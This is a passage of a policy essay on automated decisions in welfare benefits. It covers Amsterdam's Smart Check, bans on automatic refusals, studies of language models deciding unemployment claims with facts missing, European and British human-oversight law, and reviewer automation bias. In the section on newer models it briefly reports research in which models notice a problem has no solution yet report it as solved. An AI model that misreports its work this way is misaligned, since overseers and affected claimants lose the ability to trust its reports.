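Combining flags with risk scores brought 26 jurisdictions below 6%. Reviewers first checked all the flagged cases, starting with the riskiest, and then searched the rest. Where both methods reached the target, review by risk score alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination.

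This test did not use an AI tool. Chohlas-Wood took the errors that auditors had already found, judged which kinds a language model could detect from the documents, and assumed that it would flag 80% of those and that 80% of its flags would be real errors. The labour costs exclude building the system. The sevenfold difference depends largely on the times and success rates in the table. If ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the difference falls to 2.8 times. If they take 5 minutes per part, it falls to 3.5 times. One state's experienced caseworkers checked both earned and unearned income in under five minutes, where the simulation allows 20. At that speed the difference might be only about twofold, though quick checks may miss more errors.

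The combination was still cheaper in most places under every assumption Chohlas-Wood tried. Even a perfect risk score, which identified exactly which cases contained errors, cost three times as much as the combination. This suggests that much of the saving comes from telling reviewers where to look.

The simulated flags can't detect some errors under any assumptions. If a claimant never mentions a job, no document in the file will contradict the claim. In Massachusetts the flags ran out of detectable errors before the state reached 6%. The public audit data also leave out households that auditors found ineligible, so nearly every state's starting rate is lower than its official one. The data don't cover people whom the state refused either, so the simulation can't show whether flags would prevent wrongful denials or cause more of them, for example by prompting demands for extra documents.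 Nor does it measure delay. In terms of the reject rule, the simulation shows how to reduce wrong payments with the fewest hours of review, but it leaves out D.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a risk score on real welfare applicants with Smart Check, a system it began to design in 2019. Smart Check scored each application on 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and labelled those above 0.56 as worth investigating. The system never refused anyone; one employee checked the label, another investigated and a third made the decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry.

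Being referred was still unpleasant. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that investigators could demand bank statements or turn up at an applicant's home, and that more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. An honest applicant who is referred bears part of r, in worry and delayed payments. The city wanted to find more errors with fewer investigations, and hoped to save €2.4 million a year. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, objected that the plan was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. After the council's comments, the city dropped some variables, including age, but went ahead with the plan.

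The team removed nationality and gender from the model and tested it without consequences for applicants. The first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers were biased too, but against women and Dutch nationals. The team then changed the weight of different groups in the training data, and the gap between nationalities nearly vanished.

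However, "fair" could mean several things. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that the original model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones, which looks like bias against foreigners. But among those flagged, the model was wrong more often about the Dutch (40%) than the non-Dutch (33%). The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. When groups differ in how often their applications contain errors, equalising one such measure makes others worse.

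In the 2023 pilot, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding the applications that should have been flagged. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Some of this could be chance. If there were 100 wrongful flags, a split of 55 women and 45 men would produce the 22% gap, and a split at least that uneven would happen more than a third of the time with no bias.

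The excess of flags has a clearer explanation. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, but staff had flagged only about 7% of real applicants. If this was the only difference between the two groups, and the true rates were 50% and 7%, an applicant with a score of 0.56 would have had about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag only people with at least a 56% chance. Lighthouse Reports agrees that a higher threshold could easily have fixed the number of flags, but thinks the reversed bias was less straightforward.

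The city stopped the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform in the city, the pilot did well on its chosen measures and ended because of political concerns. Lighthouse Reports' version is more convincing, because it rests on the pilot's results and the project manager conceded that the city couldn't definitely say the system wasn't discriminating. Still, some people on the project wanted another year to improve it. Applicants went back to caseworkers whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased, and no one had tried to correct that bias.

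### Approve or refer, but never refuse

Some designers would let software approve a claim or pass it to staff, but never refuse one. New Zealand's ministry planned this for renewals of its main unemployment benefit. In the reject rule, a ban on automatic refusals means setting the lower limit to zero, whatever the costs.

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) builds the same principle into a system for distributing humanitarian aid, which "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone. Nowak has trained the system only on an invented population. Its scores agreed fairly well with a standard measure of food consumption on three of four real household surveys, but that measure was also one of the inputs, so the agreement was partly built in. The principle also has a loophole, because if aid runs out halfway down the queue, the people at the bottom get nothing even though no one has refused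 them. A ban on automatic refusals therefore does little to protect people unless a person reviews every case by some deadline.

In the example of 1,000 claims with enough reviewers, the ban adds 40 reviews, for people whose estimated probability of eligibility is 0.04 or less, at a total cost of 1,600. If the probabilities are right, only 2% of these people are eligible on average, so the ban prevents 800 of harm and isn't worth it. But it breaks even if 4% are eligible, and few agencies could show that their system is accurate to within two percentage points. The ban therefore protects against bad calibration at a fairly low cost.

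Ruling out automatic refusals adds much more to the total cost of mistakes when staff are scarce. If staff have time for only 300 reviews, the agency must approve everyone with p of at least 0.30. Wrongful denials fall from 20 to none, but wrongful payments rise from 125 to 245, and the total cost of mistakes rises from 70,000 to 98,000. The serious fiscal objection is that someone has to cover those payments. *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* (Turman, 2026) argues against delaying the SNAP penalties because federal taxpayers would keep paying for the mistakes of high-error states. *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach* (Rachidi, 2026) adds that improper payments affect low-income households most.

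Neither argument requires software to refuse people. An agency can keep the approval limit at 0.90 and hire enough staff to review the rest, and the ban then adds no wrongful payments. If it can't afford the staff, it could allow automatic refusals based on a plain fact the claimant has confirmed, such as being too young for a pension, but forbid those based on a score or a proxy. Many of the most hopeless claims would then never reach the queue, while someone like Buhle Sibya, who lost her grant over money for a burial, would have her deposit reviewed by a person.

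## Language models that assess claims with facts missing

The reject rule starts from an estimate of how likely a claimant is to be eligible. A language model usually gives no such number. It produces a decision with reasons, and the reasons can read equally well whether or not the file contains the facts the law requires.

Colorado's unemployment insurance pays people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. In one example, a worker resigned on 15 May, within a week of a permanent pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. The employer cited budget constraints, and similar jobs in the area paid $32 to $38. Someone who quits over a pay cut can still qualify, but only if the cut was unreasonable, they objected to it, and they didn't accept the new terms. Under the state's guide, the adjudicators who decide these claims should also consider whether the employer singled out the worker and whether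 colleagues in the same position accepted the cut. The claim file covers neither point and doesn't mention an objection.

A model makes a legal error if it refuses this claim because it treats every resignation as disqualifying. A model that applies the law correctly can still be poorly calibrated and overstate its confidence. Even a well-calibrated model can make the separate mistake of deciding too early. If 80% of workers with files like this one turn out to be eligible, 80% is the correct estimate, but the adjudicator still has a duty to ask the two questions that could settle the matter.

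Giving a model the right statute doesn't stop it from deciding a claim before it has the facts, because the statute contains only the legal test. Training may also encourage early decisions. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites research that attributes them to the way developers grade models, since a model that always guesses scores higher than one that expresses uncertainty.

### 250 questions from Colorado

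*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models decide too early. The Stanford team worked with Colorado's labour department and wrote 250 questions based on the state's law and its training materials for adjudicators. They removed one to four decisive facts from 56% of the questions, so the correct answer to those was "inconclusive". They gave the same statutes, regulations and guide to four products: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about uploaded documents.

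The four products got 84–90% of the complete cases right, but only 15% of the incomplete ones on average. A program that always answered "inconclusive" would have scored 56% overall, more than any of them. Sonnet 4.5 refused the claimant in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. Michigan's MiDAS similarly treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. Cases with only one missing fact were the hardest. Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM identified 7% of those as incomplete, while GPT 5.2 identified 70% of the cases with four missing facts.

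The wording of the request probably made the results worse, because it called for a "clear determination" in one paragraph and didn't mention that "inconclusive" was a possible answer. But a busy adjudicator might well type something similar, so the results are still a reason for caution.

### Instructions to hold back

Afane and colleagues then told three of the models to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing, name the missing facts and not assume anything unstated. The last row of the table shows the researchers' own method, SPEC, which makes the model complete a checklist before it decides.

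| System | Complete cases right | Incomplete cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, simple request | 84% | 8% |
| Sonnet 4.5, told to hold back | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3, simple request | 90% | 15% |
| Gemini 3, told to hold back | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2, simple request | 85% | 30% |
| GPT 5.2, told to hold back | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM, simple request | 90% | 8% |
| SPEC | 89% | 89% |

GPT 5.2 over-corrected. Its accuracy on incomplete cases rose from 0.30 to 0.90, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 0.85 to 0.68 because it now withheld decisions on clear cases too. The other two models showed little over-correction, and Sonnet 4.5 improved on both kinds of case.

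Even for GPT 5.2, the instructions seem worthwhile. In 1,000 claims with the same mix as the test, they would prevent 336 premature decisions but cause the model to mishandle 75 clear cases. If most of those 75 claimants are only asked an unnecessary question, the harm to each is small, although fact-finding in Colorado can take weeks, during which the claimant has no wages.

Making GPT 5.2 reason at greater length did not help. The researchers tried five standard techniques, such as having it write out its steps or having several copies debate the answer. Given the same instructions to hold back, the model recognised 49–64% of incomplete cases with these techniques and 90% without them. Adding an explicit request to look for gaps raised the figure with the techniques to 84–96%, but accuracy on complete cases fell to 50–74%.

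### A checklist before the decision

SPEC stands for Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists. It ran on Sonnet 4.5 in the main test and used separate copies of the model for separate tasks. For the worker who resigned after the pay cut, it would go roughly like this:

1. The software searches the statutes and the guide and copies out the full passages on pay cuts. It isn't allowed to draw conclusions yet.
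2. One copy of the model turns the passages into a list of requirements. These include an unreasonable cut and an objection from the worker, along with the factors the guide tells adjudicators to consider.
3. A second copy matches each item to a fact in the file and quotes the relevant words, or marks the item as unaddressed. It finds the size of the cut and the local wage, but nothing about an objection or about colleagues' pay. It may not conclude from this silence that the worker didn't object.
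4. A third copy checks the list and the matches independently, and can overturn them. It might accept that resigning within a week amounted to an objection, but it would still have no information about colleagues.
5. If no critical gap remains, the system decides. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and names the gap, so the adjudicator knows to ask the employer whose pay it cut.

The answer in step 5 is more useful to an adjudicator than a low confidence score, which doesn't show what to ask. The answer also resembles the "unknown" value that a well-designed form would allow, but here the model has to work out from ordinary prose which fact is missing.

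SPEC got 89% of the complete cases and 89% of the incomplete cases right. The researchers then removed its parts one at a time. Accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70% without the independent check in step 4, to 75% with all three tasks merged into one, and to 83% with fixed instructions instead of ones written for each question. Afane and colleagues conclude that the independent check contributes most, but the evidence for that is thin, since the difference between 70% and 75% is about seven cases. The benefit of the checklist itself is clearer, because Sonnet 4.5 got 44% of the incomplete cases right with instructions alone and 75% when a single copy worked through the whole list.

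Other research gives mixed support for a second check. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gave small models 300 claims to verify and withheld the relevant evidence. One model working alone reached a verdict on 43 claims anyway. Dividing the work into several roles, all filled by the same model, reduced this to 38, a difference that could be due to chance. Giving the auditor's role to a model three times the size reduced it to 25, but the larger model working alone did better still, with 21. An agency may gain more from a better model than from extra rounds of checking by the same one.

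### How far the 89% can be trusted

The researchers made their incomplete cases by deleting facts from complete ones, and a list of required facts is well suited to finding that kind of gap. Real files are messier because accounts can be vague or conflict. A worker may write that they "weren't happy" about the cut, so the adjudicator has to decide whether that was an objection, and the employer may remember the conversation differently. SPEC treats a direct conflict on a decisive point as a gap, but Afane and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test it on real case records.

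SPEC also accepts any stated fact that nothing else in the file contradicts. Without a rule like this, the system would demand proof of everything, but the rule leaves claimants exposed to an employer's false statement. In a simple example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a model asked for a total in dollars correctly answered that it couldn't calculate one without a price. When the question included an invented price of $3, the model used it without comment. A checklist also wouldn't catch a need that nobody thought to list, like the amputee's.

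SPEC's lead also depends on the mix of cases. In a separate trial at the same department, adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of claims. Afane and colleagues think this makes SPEC's advantage in practice even larger than in their test. This is true against the models given a simple request. But GPT 5.2 with instructions to hold back would score 87% on this mix (0.13 × 0.68 + 0.87 × 0.90), which would reduce SPEC's lead over it from nine percentage points to two. A program that never decided anything would also score 87%. An agency that buys such a system should therefore count premature decisions and unnecessary questions separately, and ignore overall accuracy.

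### Do newer models know when to stop?

The products in the Colorado test are now out of date, and the closest evidence on their successors comes from other subject areas. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers 20 sets of questions, found that larger models were hardly better at declining to answer and that training models to reason made them worse.

One reason is that a model can recognise that information is missing and answer anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, read models' intermediate reasoning as well as their final answers. One model that they had specially trained on questions with missing information recognised the problem in 77.8% of cases but declined to answer in only 63.6%. They largely closed the gap between these rates by training models to judge whether a question was answerable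 before trying to solve it. SPEC imposes the same order without retraining the model.

The problem has continued into autumn 2026. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested a range of models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and found that models can notice that a problem has no solution and still report it as solved. In Demir's test, which is closer to benefits work, a model reads a passage from a court opinion and is asked which of several legal rulings the passage relies on. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct ruling with a similar one from another case and offered "none of these" as an option. Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked a ruling in 38% of those questions, GPT-6 Luna in 67% and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81%. These are cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest current models may do much better.

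Demir also tried a second check by a different model, one that returns a probability for each option instead of text. Accepting Gemini's answer only when this model agreed cut wrong citations from 18.4% of questions to 9.4%, but raised the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily from 3.0% to 12.7%. Checking with a different model may help more than checking again with the same one, although the two experiments are too different to compare directly.

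Agencies can't always use the newest models. Benefit files are private, and some agencies require that the data never leave their own computers, so they often have to use small models that anyone can download and run.

### When staff don't agree on the answer

In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) used one of these small models, Llama 3.1, on the records of a large Canadian child welfare agency. The agency was concerned that it stayed involved with some families longer than necessary. Each family has a service plan with activities such as learning to control anger, and caseworkers write notes on every visit and phone call. The researchers asked the model whether each of 6,031 notes from 100 cases showed work on a planned activity, and compared its answers with those of a researcher who had read every note.

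Agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.604 for cases lasting under five months, 0.402 for those lasting roughly eight months to a year, and 0.470 for the longest. The notes in long cases weren't much longer, but the cases were more complicated. For example, a plan might aim for better contact between a parent and child, and then a court puts the parent under house arrest. The notes then cover the new crisis, and the model often labelled them as progress on the old plan. In cases lasting roughly eight months to a year, it did this with 47% of the notes unrelated to the plan.

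Some of these errors have technical fixes. The model missed that a hospital's initials and the term "Form 1" pointed to mental health care, which a glossary could correct. The prompt also allowed only a yes or no answer, so the model could not express doubt. Other cases were unclear even to people. One plan required the agency to find a mediator for two separated parents, and the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating. The researchers had to ask colleagues at the agency whether this counted as work on the plan, and found that managers and front-line staff might answer differently.

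No missing fact would settle that question, because staff disagree about what the plan means. A checklist could mark it as unresolved, but asking the family for more information wouldn't help. Moon and colleagues conclude that such tools can help staff find patterns in the notes but shouldn't replace their judgment. The exact figures will date quickly because the model was small and already old, but a better model won't resolve the disagreement among staff.

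### What agencies use them for

In most documented uses in benefits work, language models do not decide claims. Ohio used one to produce a shorter, plainer version of its unemployment adjudication manual. According to StateTech (2026), this cut the time staff spend on research by roughly 30%, and the agency projects a 5% cut in claim processing time. In Los Angeles, caseworkers tried a chatbot that answers questions about programmes such as Medicaid and SNAP. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot. The chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains on the hardest cases, but staff tended to use it less over time.

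These tools help staff find and understand the rules. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports Colorado's test of a tool other than SPEC, used for gathering missing facts. The tool suggested topics to follow up and drafted questions for the claimant and the employer, which an adjudicator could edit. Eight adjudicators worked on real past claims in which the worker had resigned. Each alternated weekly between working with and without the tool, in an order set at random. Together they produced 788 responses, each either a set of questions or a decision not to ask any.

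All eight found the tool useful. They spent the time it saved on editing its drafts, so they finished each claim only four seconds faster on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they followed up, they asked slightly more questions with the tool than without it, an average of 4.3 instead of 3.8. The department's quality reviewers, who didn't know which drafts had involved the tool, had no clear preference.

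The reviewers tended to prefer the tool's unedited questions to the ones the department had originally sent, by 54% to 31%. That doesn't prove the tool works, because they also preferred what the adjudicators in the trial wrote without the tool to the originals, by 56% to 26%. Those adjudicators were volunteers with no backlog to clear, and they may have been better than average, or more careful because someone was studying them. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more when an agency is overloaded and has to rely on new staff. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. The trial also didn't measure how long claimants waited or how many appealed.

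Another option is to look for gaps while the claimant is still filling in the form. Route Fifty's *New Hampshire’s benefits program embraces AI amid modernization push* (2025) reports that the state was developing an assistant with Google to collect fuller information at the start of a claim. The worker with the pay cut could then answer a question about objecting when filing, instead of weeks later. This would save both staff and claimants time, provided that the assistant doesn't give everyone many questions that few of them need.

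Some plans give the model a much more direct role in the decision. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues mention a state agency that claimed its system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. The Colorado test suggests that learning the rules would not be enough, since the four products had access to all of them. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reports that Nevada planned to have a Google model read transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and recommend a decision to the human referee. If the model recommended refusing benefits when nobody at the hearing had asked whether the worker objected to a pay cut, the referee would have to notice the omission without help.

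## Whether human reviewers catch the system's mistakes

Nevada's plan relies on a referee to notice what the model has missed. European law also relies heavily on officials to find mistakes, because some of its strictest rules on automation no longer apply when an official takes a meaningful part in a decision.

### What the law counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. According to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, one exception lets a country authorise such decisions by law if it also provides suitable safeguards, and a benefits agency would usually need this exception.

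A literal reading of "solely" lets an agency escape the rule by having a clerk click "confirm". A group of European regulators rejected this reading and asked for oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", as Green (2021) recounts in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. The reviewer needs the competence and authority to change the result. The Dutch regulator's July 2025 guidance adds that reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm doesn't use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

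In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice dealt with another way around the rule, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had calculated a loan applicant's score, a bank had refused the loan, and SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned private credit, but the same reasoning could apply to a contractor that scores claimants for an agency whose caseworkers nearly always follow the score.

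The largest penalty for automated decisions so far also comes from the private sector. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. The French regulator, CNIL, worked on the case, and its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) cites the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber says that its policies include human reviews and that it will appeal, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. A benefits agency would probably have someone sign each refusal, so a regulator would face the harder question of whether that person had really reviewed the case.

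Britain replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D in February 2026. Under the new text, in *Rights of the data subject*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Agencies may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene. The rules are stricter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health records in many disability claims. An agency can automate these only with the claimant's explicit consent, or where the law requires or authorises it and there is a substantial public interest. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

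The British data protection regulator sets out its own view in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which is draft guidance. A reviewer should:

- assess the decision before it takes effect, while it can still change
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- consider the relevant data and factors.

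This applies to every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. The draft also distinguishes a system that evaluates someone from one that only applies a rule a person has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. An income test with a fixed threshold seems to fall between the two, and an agency might argue that the safeguards don't cover it.

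The ICO's guidance on automated decisions was still a draft in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). A statutory code will follow, and courts will have to take it into account. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming.

British agencies can therefore lawfully automate a decision and offer the safeguards, or they can involve a person, in which case, as Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, they don't owe those safeguards. A claimant may lose out under the second option if the reviewer is meaningfully involved but bad at finding mistakes. Other protections remain, including ordinary benefit appeals and, as LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) points out, duties of review and transparency under other laws.

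Huq would fill the gap with an old principle of English public law. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, an education secretary had overruled a council that wanted to keep its grammar schools. He lost because he hadn't found out whether the council could select pupils without the teachers' help. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation must likewise ask whether the system is suitable and reliable. This would be useful, but the test is lenient, because a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made.

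Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the oversight duty applies even when a person makes the final decision. The Act classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 14 requires developers to design such a system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard its output or stop the system. The agency must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Software that only applies rules written by people mostly falls outside the Act's definition of AI.

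None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the EU published an amending law on 24 July. The duties will now apply to benefit systems from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise officials' discretion and seven call for meaningful involvement. Green thinks that all of them are based on the assumption that people can provide this oversight, and that most of the evidence is against that assumption.

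One reason is that agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Checking a prediction can be harder than making one. Green cites studies in which people followed bad advice and rejected good advice. Training reduced automation bias without eliminating it, and explanations sometimes made people trust wrong advice more. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges frequently overrode risk assessment tools, but often to jail defendants whom the tools had recommended releasing.

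Green also argues that oversight policies make bad systems look acceptable and shift the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected.

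Michigan's unemployment agency fits this argument fairly well, since nearly half of the re-examined fraud findings that involved staff turned out to be wrong.

Some of Green's evidence is less damning than it looks, though. A reviewer who checks an accurate system can easily make more bad changes than good ones. Suppose someone corrects 60% of the wrong results they see and spoils 5% of the right ones. If the system is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases, this person corrects 30 results and spoils about 48. If it is wrong in 20%, they correct 120 and spoil 40. The break-even error rate is

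0.05 / (0.60 + 0.05) = 7.7%.

So a finding that most overrides are wrong may only mean that the system is accurate. Counting wrong overrides also gives every mistake equal weight. If the 1,000 cases are all refusals, and a wrongful denial does 1,000 units of harm and a wrongful payment does 400, the reviewer of the more accurate system prevents 30,000 units of harm and causes about 19,000. Reviewing refusals can therefore be worthwhile even when it reduces accuracy.

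Green would require an agency to show in writing, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then to get public approval. Green doesn't want agencies to drop reviewers and let software decide alone. These requirements are a much better test than asking whether a human signs at the end. But they are demanding, and an agency could keep its existing caseworkers, biased or not, without passing any such test.

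Publishing a description of a system is not enough to show its hazards, according to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026). The study examined a Dutch city where caseworkers use a rule-based program called Avola to assess welfare claims but make the final decision themselves. The city's public register lists the data and laws behind Avola and describes the caseworkers' discretion. In workshops and interviews, eight people from the city, ombudsmen's offices and campaign groups identified hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, including refusals of benefits and claimants' inability to contest wrong decisions.

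### Advice that matches what officials already think

Besides automation bias, reviewers may be more willing to accept advice that fits a stereotype. In two experiments, researchers gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a human expert. The researchers therefore found no evidence of automation bias in this sense, although participants could still have trusted both sources too much. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether they believed the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

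When the researchers repeated the test on Dutch civil servants, the ethnic pattern did not appear. The civil servants had just lived through a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful.

*‘Just like I thought’* describes a similar experiment with Dutch police officers, who used a realistic mock-up of a system for predicting crime. The officers tended to follow recommendations that agreed with their intuition, and explanations made no difference. A reviewer who behaves this way may well catch a result that looks absurd, but is unlikely to catch one that confirms a prejudice. In Amsterdam, caseworkers would probably have accepted a fraud score that matched their biases.

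### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence on the other side comes from real decisions at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff choose which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that searches public records and rates each report from 1 to 20 by the chance that a child will later be removed from home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal is at the top of the scale, staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

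Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and checked what staff had done in each case. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool's launch.

Staff used the tool. Of the reports that belonged in the top group by the recalculated scores, they investigated 58% before the launch and 71% after it. But they didn't follow the tool blindly. They investigated 66% of all the reports it put in the top group, and 57% of those it put there by mistake.

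Reviewers were better at spotting danger that the tool had underestimated. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Later visits to the families supported these choices. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose reports should have scored higher, and for only 15% of the others.

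These results are encouraging, but staff still followed most of the mistaken top flags. Below the top group, they were not noticeably less likely to investigate when the displayed score was too high. That is worrying for fraud detection, where an inflated score can lead to an investigation of an honest claimant. The study is limited because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. A recalculated score is also still only a prediction, so some of the wrongly flagged families may have needed a visit.

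Staff also don't seem to have noticed the fault, even while they were correcting its effects. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have noticed it if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. A reviewer who sees one odd result can fix it and move on without learning that hundreds of other files have the same problem.

Overrides did not appear to worsen racial disparities. After the launch, the share of reports that staff investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues later examined four years of decisions and estimated that the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children's investigation rates, which staff reduced to 9%. This is evidence against the idea that human discretion always adds bias, though it doesn't prove that staff chose the right families.

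### When software withholds its advice

If bad advice misleads people, a system could hide advice that is likely to be wrong. The reject rule relies on a similar idea when it sends doubtful cases to staff. It also relies on reviewers who get no advice deciding as well as those who have never used the software.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 hospital clinicians in nine American states. Each clinician chose treatments for nine written cases of patients struggling to breathe. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these, and each condition has its own standard treatment. Clinicians handled the first three cases without AI. For the other six, a randomly chosen half of them saw all of a model's predictions. The rest saw only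 the good predictions, with a message in place of each bad one saying that the model "defers to you".

The table covers only the conditions for which the researchers had marked the model's prediction as potentially harmful.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Bad prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
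| Bad prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed as many needed ones as colleagues who had seen the bad advice, and significantly more than when they worked without AI. The remaining difference in overall accuracy, 55% against 62%, could be due to chance.

The clinicians had to confirm beforehand that they understood a withheld prediction was not an opinion either way. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still treated it as a "no", or that the conditions left on the screen came to mind more easily. Among clinicians who had never used such tools at work, the share of treatments missed was 13 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 2 points higher among those who had. The study was too small to be sure that the two groups differed. Everyone did the cases without AI first, so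 tiredness may explain a little of the result.

A real system would probably do worse. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, which no agency can do with a claim it has not yet decided.

A caseworker could easily make the same mistake. If the screen confirms a claimant's income and address but gives no result for disability, the caseworker may take the blank to mean that the claimant isn't disabled. Naming the missing fact, such as "no medical report since March", might help, though this experiment didn't test it.

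The results also affect the calculation of when to refer a case. With the same harms as before, a review cost of 40 and a claimant who is 50% likely to be eligible, approving costs 200 on average. If reviewers are wrong in a share x of cases, a referral costs 40 + 700x, so referring is better only if x is below about 23%. The clinicians were wrong 45% of the time after the model deferred, but their cases were hard and unlike benefit claims, so that figure doesn't carry over. Still, an agency that simply assumes a 10% error rate could be sending people to a review that leaves them worse off.

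### What reviewers need

The Allegheny staff had several advantages. They had heard the call, which was not an input to the tool, and they could look up the county's records, which still held the correct entry where the tool had wrongly recorded a zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether staff hired later would do as well. If not, review could get worse as experienced people leave, even if nothing else changes.

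A reviewer who sees only the score and the form it came from has no such advantage. To give reviewers that advantage, the agency has to provide the claimant's letters, the assessor's notes or time for a phone call.

Green cites studies in which people also made better decisions when they had to make a preliminary judgment before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. Making that judgment takes nearly as long as deciding the case without software, so an agency might require it only for refusals and large cuts.

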